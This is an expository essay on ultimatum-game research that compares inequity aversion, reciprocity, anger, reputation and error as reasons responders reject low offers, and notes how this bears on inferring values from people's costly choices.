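# Inferring motives from costly human choices and the risk of misreading values

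## The ultimatum game and what a rejection leaves unexplained

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which two people divide a sum of money. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, each receives the share named. If she rejects, neither receives anything. Suppose the proposer offers to keep $8 of a $10 sum and give the responder $2. If she rejects the offer, she gives up the $2 she could have had.

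Real responders often reject offers, and experimenters have been trying to establish why since the first study of the game appeared in 1982. The answer matters outside the laboratory because people routinely infer what others care about from what they do, and engineers now build AI systems to make the same kind of inference. Even a choice that costs the chooser money, which looks like unusually good evidence, is hard to interpret. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall the decision researcher Amnon Rapoport arguing that the ultimatum game is one of the most complex in experimental economics. They grant that the rules could hardly be simpler, but say the motivations behind the moves are extremely diverse.

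### What money alone predicts, and what people do

A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, because someone offered $2 is choosing between $2 and nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money can predict this, and so offers the smallest amount the rules allow, perhaps one cent. Reasoning this way, from the last move back to the first, is called backward induction.

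The ultimatum game has more than one equilibrium. As Güth and Kocher point out, a responder who will reject anything below $5 and a proposer who offers $5 are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing course alone. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because it depends on a threat that a responder who wants only money has no reason to carry out once a low offer has arrived.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the 1982 experiment with small sums, between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, first-time proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and 7 of the 21 offered exactly half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only 2 of 21 proposers offered half. Responders rejected 5 of those 21 offers.

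Larger collections of data show much the same pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent on average, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. The rejection rate averages over all the offers proposers chose to make, and most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept, so it doesn't measure how often responders reject $2 out of $10. Acceptance falls as the offer shrinks, and Güth and Kocher describe it as dropping quickly towards zero below 20 per cent. An offer of $2 is therefore close to the point where some responders accept and others reject.

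Self-interest explains the proposers' generosity more easily than it explains the rejections. A proposer who offers $4 and is nearly certain of acceptance can expect about $6. Offering $2 does equally well only if three in four responders accept it. Given how responders actually behave, proposers earn the most by offering around 40 per cent or an equal split, so a purely greedy proposer with accurate expectations would look fair. There is no equally obvious selfish explanation for a responder who gives up $2 in a single game with a stranger.

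How the players get their roles also matters. In most experiments, neither player has earned the money. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, equal splits almost disappeared and offers settled at around a third of the sum. The proposer's role had sold for about twice as much as the responder's, so a third was roughly in proportion to what the players had paid.

### Variants of the game

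Several modified games recur in the research on motives. Each changes what a rejection does, or what the players know.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the division. Fear of rejection therefore cannot explain why a dictator gives any of it away.

In the impunity game, the responder can reject an offer but can't reduce the proposer's payoff. A responder who rejects $2 loses the $2, while the proposer keeps the $8. The proposer does learn of the rejection, so the responder can still use it to send a message. The private impunity game has the same payoffs but rules this out, because the proposer never finds out about the rejection.

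Güth and Kocher fit several of these games into one scheme. Let *x* be the proposer's share and *y* the responder's. If the responder accepts, they earn *x* and *y*. If she rejects, they earn α*x* and β*y*, where the experimenter sets α and β from 0 to 1. The ultimatum game has α = β = 0, so a rejection wipes out both shares. The impunity game has α = 1 and β = 0. With α = β = 1, the responder's answer changes nobody's earnings, so the game is a dictator game in which the recipient can voice an objection. The scheme also measures a punishment's effectiveness as the proposer's loss divided by the responder's loss. In the $2 case that is 8 divided by 2, so each dollar the responder gives up takes four from the proposer. In the impunity game the ratio is zero.

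*Ultimatum game* (2023), a paper on regret as a source of rejections, uses the name "mini-ultimatum game" for a version in which the proposer can choose between only two splits. One split might give the proposer $8 and the responder $2, while the other gives each of them $5. This design is useful because an experimenter can keep the $8–$2 split fixed and change the alternative, so that responders are offered the same $2 by proposers who passed up different options.

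Experimenters can also use the strategy method, in which responders state what they would accept before they know the offer. Some versions ask about every possible offer, and others ask only for the minimum the responder would accept. Both yield far more information per person than a single yes or no. But rejection rates in the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled were about 13 percentage points higher under the strategy method, so the procedure itself seems to affect the answers. Asking only for a minimum also assumes that anyone who accepts $3 will accept $4 and $7. Most people do behave that way, but a few responders reject offers of more than half, and a stated minimum can't record those rejections.

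### Higher stakes

People may reject $2 out of $10 because the sums are small enough that they can afford to. In *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) surveyed the experiments on stake size and found no clear common result. Some studies found a difference after raising the sum by a few dollars, while others found none even after multiplying it many times over.

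Rejections are hard to study partly because proposers rarely make low offers. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed a game that produced many low offers and ran it in villages in India. The largest sum was a thousand times the smallest and equal to roughly a year's income. As the stakes rose, the rejection rate approached zero. A 2015 blog post, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, gives some of the counts. With about a month's income to divide, responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers, while at the highest stakes they rejected one in 24. Twenty-four decisions is a small sample, but the direction is clear enough. People will give up money to reject a low offer, even quite a lot of it, but nearly all of them accept once the amount they would lose is large enough.

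At ordinary stakes, whether responders reject an offer depends much more on their share of the sum than on the amount they would receive. Oosterbeek and colleagues calculated that increasing the sum by 48 per cent reduces rejections about as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. If the offer is 40 per cent of $37, which is close to the average sum in their data, the larger sum would give the responder about $7 more, while the extra percentage point would add 37 cents.

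None of this identifies the motive. The theories that Karagözoğlu and Urhan review include one in which people care about their relative share and one in which they return unkindness for unkindness. Both predict fewer rejections when the stakes become very large. If a responder stops rejecting offers when it would cost her a month's wages, that shows there is a limit to what she will give up, but not why she rejected offers at lower stakes.

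### Other societies

The pattern from university laboratories does not hold everywhere. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies and found widely varying results. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), a paper on simulating such groups with language models, collects some of the figures. Hadza responders in Tanzania rejected 24 per cent of all offers and 43 per cent of offers worth a fifth of the sum or less. Machiguenga proposers in Peru offered only about a quarter, yet responders rejected fewer than 5 per cent of their offers. Tsimané responders in Bolivia rejected no offers, even low ones. The Aché of Paraguay also rejected none, but their usual offer was half, so there is little evidence of how they would have treated a low one.

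Later work by Henrich's team found an even wider range. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook unit that uses the team's data, reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent and that none accepted an offer of zero. But in *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that most villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted even zero.

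The data don't show that Kenyan farmers value fairness and Yasawans do not. A Yasawan who accepts an offer of nothing might be indifferent to the split, or might think it unfair but also think it wrong to punish a neighbour over it. Attempts to tie rejection rates to broader cultural traits have mostly failed. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders in Asia rejected more often than responders in the United States, and that Americans in the west rejected less often than those in the east. But national scores for individualism, respect for authority and trust did not account for rejection rates. They also warn against treating one city as representative of its country. Two studies that compared offers in the United States and Japan reached opposite conclusions about which country's proposers gave more.

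### Motive, value and revealed preference

Revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is an economic method for inferring a person's preferences from what she picks when she could have picked something else. If she takes A while B is available, the economist ranks A above B for her. As long as her choices never contradict one another, directly or through a chain of other choices, a single ranking can reproduce them all. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no account of her reasons.

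The responder had to choose between (8, 2) and (0, 0), where the first number is the proposer's money and the second is her own. She chose (0, 0), so she preferred it. But the numbers leave out who made the offer, what else the proposer could have done, and who would hear of her answer, and she may have been reacting to any of these.

A motive is what moved a person to make one particular choice, while a value is something she cares about across situations and would endorse on reflection. The responder might reject $2 in a flash of anger and wish the next morning that she had taken it. Her motive was then anger, and it would be a mistake to list "punishing strangers" among her values. The experimenter would record the same rejection if she had instead refused calmly, out of a belief in equal shares that also governs how she splits a restaurant bill and how she votes.

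Many motives could explain a rejection. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026) reviews 31 studies and tabulates what drove responders in each. The drivers include rejection of an unfair offer, fear, spite, impatience, anger, adherence to a social norm, dislike of inequality and a feeling of powerlessness. These labels overlap, and some may describe the same thing. Even so, someone who wants to help the responder next time will act differently depending on which label is right.

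If the responder dislikes unequal outcomes, whatever caused them, a helper should look for even splits on her behalf, perhaps even where an uneven one would leave her better off. If she was paying back an unkind proposer, she needs a different proposer, and an uneven split decided by a coin toss may not trouble her. If she was angry, she might only need ten minutes before she answers. If she wants to be known for refusing low offers, other people need to hear about the refusal, so in an anonymous game it is most useful to tell her that nobody will. She may also have misunderstood the rules and thought that a refusal would bring a better offer, in which case she needs them explained and will then accept the $2.

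Help that suits one motive can do harm when the motive is different. Some people have a settled policy of refusing low offers, which earns them more because proposers expect it and offer more, although each actual refusal is a loss. A helper should announce this policy before the proposer moves. The ten-minute pause that saves an angry responder from a choice she will regret would hurt a responder with this policy, because it raises offers only while proposers believe that nobody can talk her out of it.

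Watching a responder play more rounds of the same game isn't enough to identify her motive either. Say she rejects $1, $2 and $3 and accepts $4. Her minimal acceptable offer must be more than $3 and at most $4, but a taste for equality, a grudge, a temper or a reputation to protect could each explain it.

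## Five explanations of why people reject unfair offers

Rejecting $2 costs the proposer $8, so the responder isn't being altruistic in any simple sense. Simple spite is little better as an explanation, because many people in the dictator game give away money they could keep. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, point out that someone who always puts a positive value on other people's money, or always a negative one, would not both reject offers and give money away. An explanation of rejections therefore has to cover when and why a responder turns against the proposer.

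Researchers have proposed five main reasons why people reject unfair offers: a dislike of unequal shares, retaliation for unkindness, anger, concern for reputation or commitment, and error. These explanations predict different behavior when an experimenter changes who sets the split, how much a rejection costs the proposer, or who finds out about it.

### A dislike of unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people will pay to make an outcome more equal, whether that means helping someone who has less or pulling down someone who has more. They call this inequity aversion. In a two-player game, a person's utility is

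U = own money − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The number α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible.

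If the responder accepts $2 out of $10, she ends up $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her. If she rejects, both players get nothing, so rejecting is worth 0. She therefore rejects when α is above 1/3.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any offer below half. Set the whole sum to 1 and call the responder's share *s*. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, the gap is 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). This is zero or more when *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so she accepts only if

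*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is a fifth of the sum when α is 1/3 and three tenths when α is 0.75. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. The responder accepts every offer of half or more, because she could remove a gap in her own favour only by destroying the whole sum, and she never prefers that when β is below 1. The theory does not explain the few responders who reject more than half.

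A responder with an α of 1/3 will give up a dollar only if doing so takes at least four dollars from the proposer. Rejecting $2 when the proposer would keep $8 meets that ratio exactly.

Fehr and Schmidt use the equal split as the standard of fairness because laboratory players are strangers who get their roles at random. If players had paid for their roles, as in the auctions that Güth and Tietz ran, an equal split would be less obviously fair, and the formula would need a different standard.

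Fehr and Schmidt's best argument for their theory comes from games in which people look selfish. Suppose several responders see the same low offer, and a random draw picks one of those who accept. A responder who hates inequality can't prevent it if anyone else accepts, because the proposer still keeps the larger share. By refusing, she only gives up her own chance of some money. Fehr and Schmidt show that there is an equilibrium in which every responder accepts an offer of zero, however much they dislike inequality. In an experiment of this kind by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth and final round. Someone who watched only this market might conclude that the responders cared only about money. But on Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people with the same preferences could reject $2 in a two-person game, where a refusal does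 level the outcome.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival theory of inequity aversion in 2000. Steiner (2008) compares it with Fehr and Schmidt's theory in the thesis *Social Preferences in Bargaining Games*. In Bolton and Ockenfels's theory, each person cares about her own money and her share of the total, with an equal share as the ideal. In Fehr and Schmidt's, she compares herself with each other player separately. If three players receive $9, $5 and $1, the player with $5 has exactly the average, so she would be content according to Bolton and Ockenfels. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she minds both having less than the player with $9 and having more than the player with $1.

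With two players the theories usually agree, but they can differ about large sums. One example of a Bolton–Ockenfels utility function is

*a* × (own money) − (*b*/2) × (own share − 1/2)²

where *a* is the weight on money and *b* the weight on fairness. Accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2*a* − 0.045*b*. Rejecting is worth 0, since the theory treats two people who both get nothing as having equal shares. The responder therefore rejects if *b* is more than about 44 times *a*. If the offer is $200 out of $1,000, *b* has to be more than about 4,400 times *a*. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula every term grows with the sum, so the threshold for α is 1/3 in both cases. The near-disappearance of rejections in Indian villages, when the players divided about a year's income, fits this Bolton–Ockenfels function better. Fehr and Schmidt concede that their straight-line formula may not be fully realistic and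 say that they chose it for simplicity.

### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Nobody can observe α directly, so Fehr and Schmidt roughly estimated its distribution in the population from rejections in earlier ultimatum games. They assigned an α of 0 to 30 per cent of people, 0.5 to 30 per cent, 1 to 30 per cent and 4 to the remaining 10 per cent. The smallest offers these groups would accept are, respectively, nothing, a quarter, a third and four ninths of the sum, so 70 per cent of responders would reject $2 out of $10.

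Fehr and Schmidt then checked whether the same population could produce the behaviour seen in other games. One was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund and can then spend money to punish those who paid too little. They calculated that about 61 per cent of four-person groups drawn from their assumed population could sustain full cooperation. In the experiment, roughly 80 per cent of players cooperated fully. They called this roughly consistent and described the exercise as a crude first test.

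The economist Avner Shaked thought it was hardly a test. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), he objected that the theory has infinitely many free parameters and can therefore predict anything from competitive to cooperative behaviour, depending on their values. In *Experimental economics* (2010), Binmore and Shaked used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study to argue for stricter methods. They argued that the ultimatum data did not uniquely determine the 1999 distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt had changed it when they had new data to explain.

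Fehr and Schmidt had indeed changed their distribution of α. In three later papers on contracts they used only two types of people, 60 per cent with an α of 0 and 40 per cent with an α of 2. The second type rejects any offer below two fifths of the total. Under the new distribution, 40 per cent of responders would reject $2 out of $10, and the same 40 per cent would reject $3.50. Under the old one, 70 per cent would reject $2 and 10 per cent would reject $3.50.

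Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits. They said they had cut the types from four to two because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four, and that they would not have used the same two types in all three papers if they had been fitting numbers to each result. They also said that the contract experiments were not designed to test the theory and were no evidence that inequity aversion exists as a motive. Eckel and Gintis (2009) defended them in *Blaming the Messenger*, citing many other experiments as evidence for the motive. In a rejoinder also called *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any fact in their critique. They accepted that social preferences are real and said the only question was whether Fehr and Schmidt had proceeded scientifically.

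The reply is convincing on whether Fehr and Schmidt tuned their numbers to each new result, but the critics are right that the data leave the distribution largely undetermined. Two sets of numbers that differ by 30 percentage points on an ordinary offer of $2 can't both describe how common inequity aversion is. The derivation of the 1/3 threshold doesn't depend on either set. Even so, if the only evidence for a responder's α is that she rejected $2, saying that she rejected it because her α is above 1/3 only restates the rejection. Her α would begin to explain something if it also predicted what she does in other games, and Fehr and Schmidt themselves proposed this test of the theory.

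### Paying back an unkind proposer

The inequity-aversion formula does not include the reason the shares are unequal. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep the theory usable, because a model of intentions has to include what each player believes about the other.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, had already built such a model. In it, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them, and they judge how someone has treated them by the intention behind the act. Rabin's model did not deal with the order in which players move, which is awkward for a game where the responder sees the offer before she answers. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the idea to games with successive moves in 2004. In their theory the responder's utility is

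U = own money + *Y* × (her kindness to the proposer) × (the kindness she perceives in the proposer)

where *Y* measures how much she cares about reciprocity. Unkindness counts as a negative number. If the proposer has been unkind, she raises her own utility by being unkind in return, since two negatives multiply to a positive.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in money. They take what one player intends to give the other and subtract the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given, ignoring options that would waste money. The kindness of a $2 offer therefore depends on what else the proposer could have done.

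Suppose the alternative was to give each player $5, and the responder thinks the proposer expected her to accept either offer. The midpoint between $5 and $2 is $3.50, so the $2 offer has a kindness of −1.50. Rejecting it leaves the proposer with $8 less than accepting would, so rejecting is $8 less kind. This adds *Y* × 8 × 1.50, or 12*Y*, to the value of rejecting, but she gives up $2. She rejects if *Y* is above 1/6.

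If the proposer's only alternative was to keep all $10, the midpoint is $1 and the same $2 offer has a kindness of +1. Rejecting it would harm someone who had been kind to her, so she accepts, however much she cares about reciprocity. If the proposer had no alternative, the most and the least he could give were both $2, so the kindness is zero, the reciprocity term disappears, and she again accepts.

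Her beliefs about the proposer's expectations also matter. In the case with the $5 alternative, if she thinks he offered the $2 expecting her to reject it, then in her view he was choosing between giving her $5 and giving her nothing. The kindness falls to −2.50, and a *Y* above 1/10 is enough for a rejection. A responder with a *Y* of 1/8 would therefore accept $2 if she thinks the proposer expected her to accept it, but reject it if she thinks he expected a rejection.

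Some researchers who explain rejections by reciprocity think that intentions are not all that matters. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of various divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 to +100. The students gave an 8–2 split an average of about −72 when the divider could have chosen any whole-franc split, −31.5 when 8–2 was the only possibility, and −9.1 when he could only have offered less. The alternatives clearly mattered, in the direction Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory predicts. But that theory treats 8–2 as neutral when the divider has no choice and kind when he could only have offered less, while the students on average found it somewhat unkind in both cases.

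Falk and Fischbacher calculate the kindness of an act by multiplying the difference between the players' payoffs by an intention factor. For the $2 offer, the difference is 2 − 8 = −6. The intention factor is 1 when the proposer chose the inequality freely and smaller when he didn't. A responder who judges kindness this way still resents an unequal split that nobody intended, but less strongly, and she may or may not reject it.

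### Two kinds of anger

Suppose the responder refused simply because she was angry. Her anger may have stopped her from weighing her options, so she refused even though she would rather have had $2 than nothing and would have said so ten minutes later. Or her anger may have changed what she wanted. In that case, while she was angry, she wanted the proposer to lose money and was willing to give up $2 to make that happen, and she could still compare her loss with the proposer's.

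In *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019) formally model anger as a wish to hurt. They leave out anger that impairs clear thinking, but mention an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas that suggests people can experience both. Gneezy and Imas had some players anger their opponents before a contest. The angered opponents did better where strength decided the result and worse where winning took cool thinking. Battigalli and colleagues say their approach can represent the first effect but not the second.

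Their model begins with frustration, which they define as the money a person expected at the start minus the most she can still get, or zero if she can still get as much as she expected. The responder's utility when she makes her choice is

U = own money − θ × frustration × proposer's money

where θ is her sensitivity to anger. The more frustrated she is, the more each dollar in the proposer's hands bothers her.

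Say she expected $4, about the average offer, and is offered $2. The most she can now get is $2, so her frustration is 4 − 2 = 2. Accepting is worth 2 − θ × 2 × 8, or 2 − 16θ, and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects if θ is above 1/8.

If she had expected $5, her frustration would be 3 and she would reject the $2 offer if her θ were above 1/12. If she had expected $2.50, she would reject it only if her θ were above 1/2. If she had expected $2 or less, she would feel no frustration and would accept whatever her θ. A responder with a θ of 1/10 would therefore reject $2 on a day when she expected an equal split and accept it on a day when she expected $4, although her preferences and the offer are the same on both days.

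How much she expects to receive depends partly on how she plans to respond. Suppose the proposer has to choose between a $5–$5 and an $8–$2 split, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she plans to accept either, she expects $3.50 on average, and an offer of $2 leaves her $1.50 short. If she plans to reject the $2, she expects only $2.50, and the same offer leaves her 50 cents short. With a θ of 1/4, she would be angry enough to reject the $2 if she had planned to accept it, but calm enough to accept it if she had planned to reject it. She could stick only to a plan that leaves her answer partly to chance. Asking such a person in advance what she will do with a low offer may not get a reliable answer, even if she is honest.

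Battigalli and colleagues also offer three rules for whom she gets angry with. With simple anger, a frustrated person wants to hurt whoever is there. Their example is a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. If she blames behaviour, she is angry only with people who could have left her better off by acting differently. If she blames intentions, she also considers what they were trying to do, and blames a proposer less if she thinks he had been likely to offer $5. The rules matter most when the proposer didn't set the split. If a random draw produces $2 after she had hoped for $5, someone with simple anger may still reject it to hurt the proposer, while someone who blames behaviour or intentions accepts. If she knew beforehand that $2 was the only possible offer, she isn't frustrated and accepts under all three rules.

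Julio Rotemberg has a different account of what makes a responder angry. As Battigalli and colleagues describe it, people begin by assuming that others are at least slightly altruistic, and turn against anyone whose behaviour rules that out. On this view, a $2 offer angers a responder because it reveals that the proposer lacks even that slight altruism, so she might be angry even if she expected it. An offer drawn at random shouldn't bother her, because it reveals nothing about the proposer.

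Anger as a wish to hurt can look much like negative reciprocity, since either may lead a responder to pay to harm someone who treated her badly. But reciprocity can make people hostile before anything has happened. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, a proposer who expects a rejection may see the responder as unkind for planning it and make a low offer to punish her. She then rejects the offer, as he expected. In the frustration model, the proposer is never angry, because he moves first and nothing can have disappointed him yet, so he tries to earn as much as he can.

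The impunity game, where the proposer keeps $8 whatever the responder does, distinguishes the two kinds of anger. For the responder who expected $4, accepting the $2 is worth 2 − 16θ and rejecting it is worth 0 − 16θ. The anger term is the same in both cases, so accepting is better by $2 whatever the value of θ. Someone who wants to hurt the proposer has no reason to reject, because rejecting doesn't hurt him. But a responder whose anger has overridden her preferences isn't making this comparison, and she may refuse the $2 because taking it is intolerable at that moment, even though only she loses by it.

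### Reputation, habit and commitment

A responder who wants only money can still have a reason to reject $2 if she will play again. The refusal costs her $2 today. If later proposers hear of it and offer her $4 instead of $2, she recovers the loss in the next game and gains $2 in each game after that. This is the calculating form of reputation concern. Falk and Fischbacher distinguish it sharply from reciprocity, because someone with this motive retaliates only for a future reward.

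Refusing low offers to build a reputation works only if proposers have some doubt about the responder. If everyone knows how many games she will play and that she cares only about money, she will accept $2 in the last game because she has no reputation left to protect. By backward induction, she then has no reason to refuse in any earlier game. But if proposers think she might truly hate low offers, she can profit by refusing them in the early games, even if she is selfish.

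Most ultimatum experiments remove this incentive. The players meet once and anonymously, and Fehr and Charness say that experimenters choose this design because it rules out reputation concerns with certainty. Players who believe the experimenter have no reason to calculate how a refusal will affect their reputation, but they may still refuse out of habit. Most people bargain mainly with relatives, colleagues, landlords and shopkeepers, who will remember what they accepted. A person who has learned never to take an insulting offer may follow the same rule in a laboratory, where refusing no longer earns her anything.

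According to Fehr and Schmidt's reply, Binmore and Shaked think that people arrive at the laboratory with a variety of social norms, that the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them, and that the resulting behaviour persists if it is close to an equilibrium. Offering half and refusing anything less is an equilibrium of the ultimatum game, so a norm of equal splits could last. Fehr and Schmidt object that Binmore and Shaked don't say which norms people have or which presentation triggers which norm. Without those details, almost any result could be attributed to some norm after the fact. Shaked had made much the same complaint about inequity aversion.

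The economist Robert Frank proposed a different link between rejection and advantage, most fully in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A purely calculating responder can't credibly threaten to reject $2, but one who gets furious at low offers can, because her anger will make her reject them even when she loses money by it. A proposer who recognises her temper therefore offers more. Frank argues that emotions such as anger serve as commitments. They bind people to act against their immediate interest, which benefits them overall because others anticipate it. A settled policy of refusing low offers is the same kind of commitment without the emotion.

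In the frustration model, being prone to anger can earn the responder more money. Suppose the proposer must choose between $5–$5 and $8–$2, and the responder expects $5. If her θ is above 1/12, she will reject $2. A proposer who knows this offers $5, because a $2 offer would earn nothing. The responder then gets $5 without having to reject anything, while a calmer person would have gotten $2. Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-player games in which one player moves first and the other responds. If the first player knows how prone to anger the second is, the second never does worse in equilibrium than if she cared only about money.

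They also show that her temper may not help her at all. If the same responder expects $2 from the start, an offer of $2 doesn't frustrate her, so she accepts it, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. This outcome and the one in which she gets $5 are both stable for a person with the same temper. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the woman who takes $2 has a milder character than the one who gets $5.

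Frank's argument requires that proposers can recognise an angry temperament, and that calm people can't easily fake one. There is some evidence for the first condition. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, report that van Leeuwen and colleagues showed outside observers photographs of responders, taken before the responders knew anything about the game. The observers did better than chance at picking out the responders who later rejected low offers. In anonymous experiments, proposers can't see the responder, so an angry temperament doesn't bring her a better offer, and she loses money whenever it makes her reject one.

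In Frank's theory, the responder rejects the offer out of anger, not to gain from it. The advantages of being prone to anger are meant to explain why people have that temperament at all. His theory therefore fits with anger as her motive, but it conflicts with the idea that she is building a reputation. A person who rejected only for the sake of later offers would take the $2 once she was sure that nobody would find out, whereas Frank's responder would still refuse it.

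### Mistakes

The remaining explanation is that the responder has no special preferences and rejects the $2 by mistake, even though she wants it. She may have misunderstood the rules or be choosing somewhat erratically, as people often do when little is at stake.

Mistakes are a plausible explanation for rejections. People who choose erratically make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, so a responder will reject $2 more often than $4, which is the usual pattern. Experience may be slow to correct her. Rejecting $2 costs her $2 and costs the proposer $8, so proposers have more reason to learn to make higher offers than responders have to learn to accept low ones. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that their fairness theory might need an element of randomness to account for the choices it predicts wrongly, so a researcher can believe that both errors and fairness play a part.

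On its own, however, error makes a prediction that none of the other explanations share. If a selfish responder chooses erratically, her chance of rejecting an offer should depend only on how much money she would lose. She should be just as likely to reject $2 when the proposer keeps $8 as when he also gets $2. She should also reject $2 equally often whether he chose the split, had it forced on him, or keeps his $8 even if she rejects.

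### What each explanation predicts

The motives can work together, so a rejection may have no single cause. Aina and colleagues combine the frustration model with inequity aversion by adding the two penalties. A responder who expected $4 and is offered $2 then values accepting at 2 − 16θ − 6α, where α is Fehr and Schmidt's symbol for her dislike of being behind. Anger alone makes her reject if θ is above 1/8, and inequity aversion alone does if α is above 1/3. If her θ is 1/16 and her α is 1/5, neither motive is enough by itself, but together they make accepting worth 2 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so she rejects.

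Three variants of the game help to tell the explanations apart. In the first, a random draw, not the proposer, sets the $8–$2 split, and the responder had hoped for more. The second is the impunity game. The third is an ordinary ultimatum game, but the responder plays it only once and nobody can ever connect the rejection with her. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a responder who would reject $2 in the ordinary game for that reason alone.

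The impunity game is a weaker test of inequity aversion than it might appear, because inequity aversion and negative reciprocity both predict that the responder accepts. If she refuses, she loses $2 and ends up $8 behind the proposer instead of $6, so a person who hates inequality accepts for the same reason that she rejects in the ordinary game. A person who wants to repay the proposer for an unfair offer also accepts, because he keeps his $8 either way. If people do reject in the impunity game, the likely reasons are overriding anger, habit, error or the wish to make a point to someone.

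| Why she rejects $2 in the ordinary game | A random draw set the split | The proposer keeps $8 regardless | Nobody will know that she rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal shares | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Negative reciprocity, judging intentions only | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Negative reciprocity, judging intentions and outcomes | Less likely to reject | Accepts | Rejects |
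| Anger that overrides her preferences | May reject, if the draw angers her | May reject | May reject |
| Anger as a wish to hurt, aimed at anyone present | Rejects, if disappointed enough | Accepts | Rejects |
| Anger as a wish to hurt, aimed only at someone to blame | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Reputation concern | Accepts, unless refusing would still impress later proposers | Rejects only if later proposers will hear of it | Accepts |
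| Habit, or a commitment that rests on emotion | Depends on what sets off the habit or emotion | Depends on what sets off the habit or emotion | Rejects |
| Error | Rejects as often as in the ordinary game | Rejects as often as in the ordinary game | Rejects as often as in the ordinary game |

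## Do responders object to the unequal outcome or to the proposer's intention?

A responder who dislikes unequal shares should reject $2 out of $10 however the split came about, while one who wants to punish an unkind proposer should reject it only if the proposer could have offered more. Experimenters can therefore separate the two motives by keeping the offer at $2 and changing the proposer's other options, or changing who or what picks the split.

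The same comparison shows how far mistakes can explain rejections, since mistakes should be equally common in every version.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers a choice between two splits in each of four games. One split was always 8–2, with 8 for the proposer. In three of the games, the other was 5–5, 2–8 or 10–0, depending on the game. In the fourth it was also 8–2, so the proposer had no real choice.

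When the proposer could have chosen a 5–5 split, 44.4 per cent of responders rejected 8–2. The rate fell to 18 per cent when he had no alternative and to 8.9 per cent when his only alternative was to keep everything. When the alternative was 2–8, he could be more generous only by taking the small share himself. Responders then rejected 8–2 less often than when he could have split the money equally, but more often than when he had no choice.

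Inequity aversion predicts the same rejection rate in all four games, but the rate fell by four fifths between the 5–5 game and the 10–0 game, so the proposer's options must matter a great deal. However, a responder who judged only intentions would never reject an 8–2 split that the proposer couldn't avoid, and 18 per cent of responders did. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, read these figures as a sign that responders have both motives.

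If responders made mistakes at the same rate in every game, the 8.9 per cent also implies that mistakes could account for at most about a fifth of the rejections in the 5–5 game.

Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, repeated the test with more alternatives and 427 student responders in Hamburg. Each responder answered for every game, so their answers also show whether the same people reject 8–2 under different conditions.

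| The proposer's alternative to 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 9–1 | 32% |
| 7–3 | 55% |
| 5–5 | 57% |
| 4–3 | 54% |
| 3–7 | 48% |
| 3–4 | 49% |

The pattern matches the earlier one, but far more responders rejected when the proposer had no choice. One reason may be that a rejection cost a responder less than four cents on average. The 2 units in the offer were worth €4, but Hinz and Nicklisch paid only about one responder in ten, for one randomly drawn game out of twelve.

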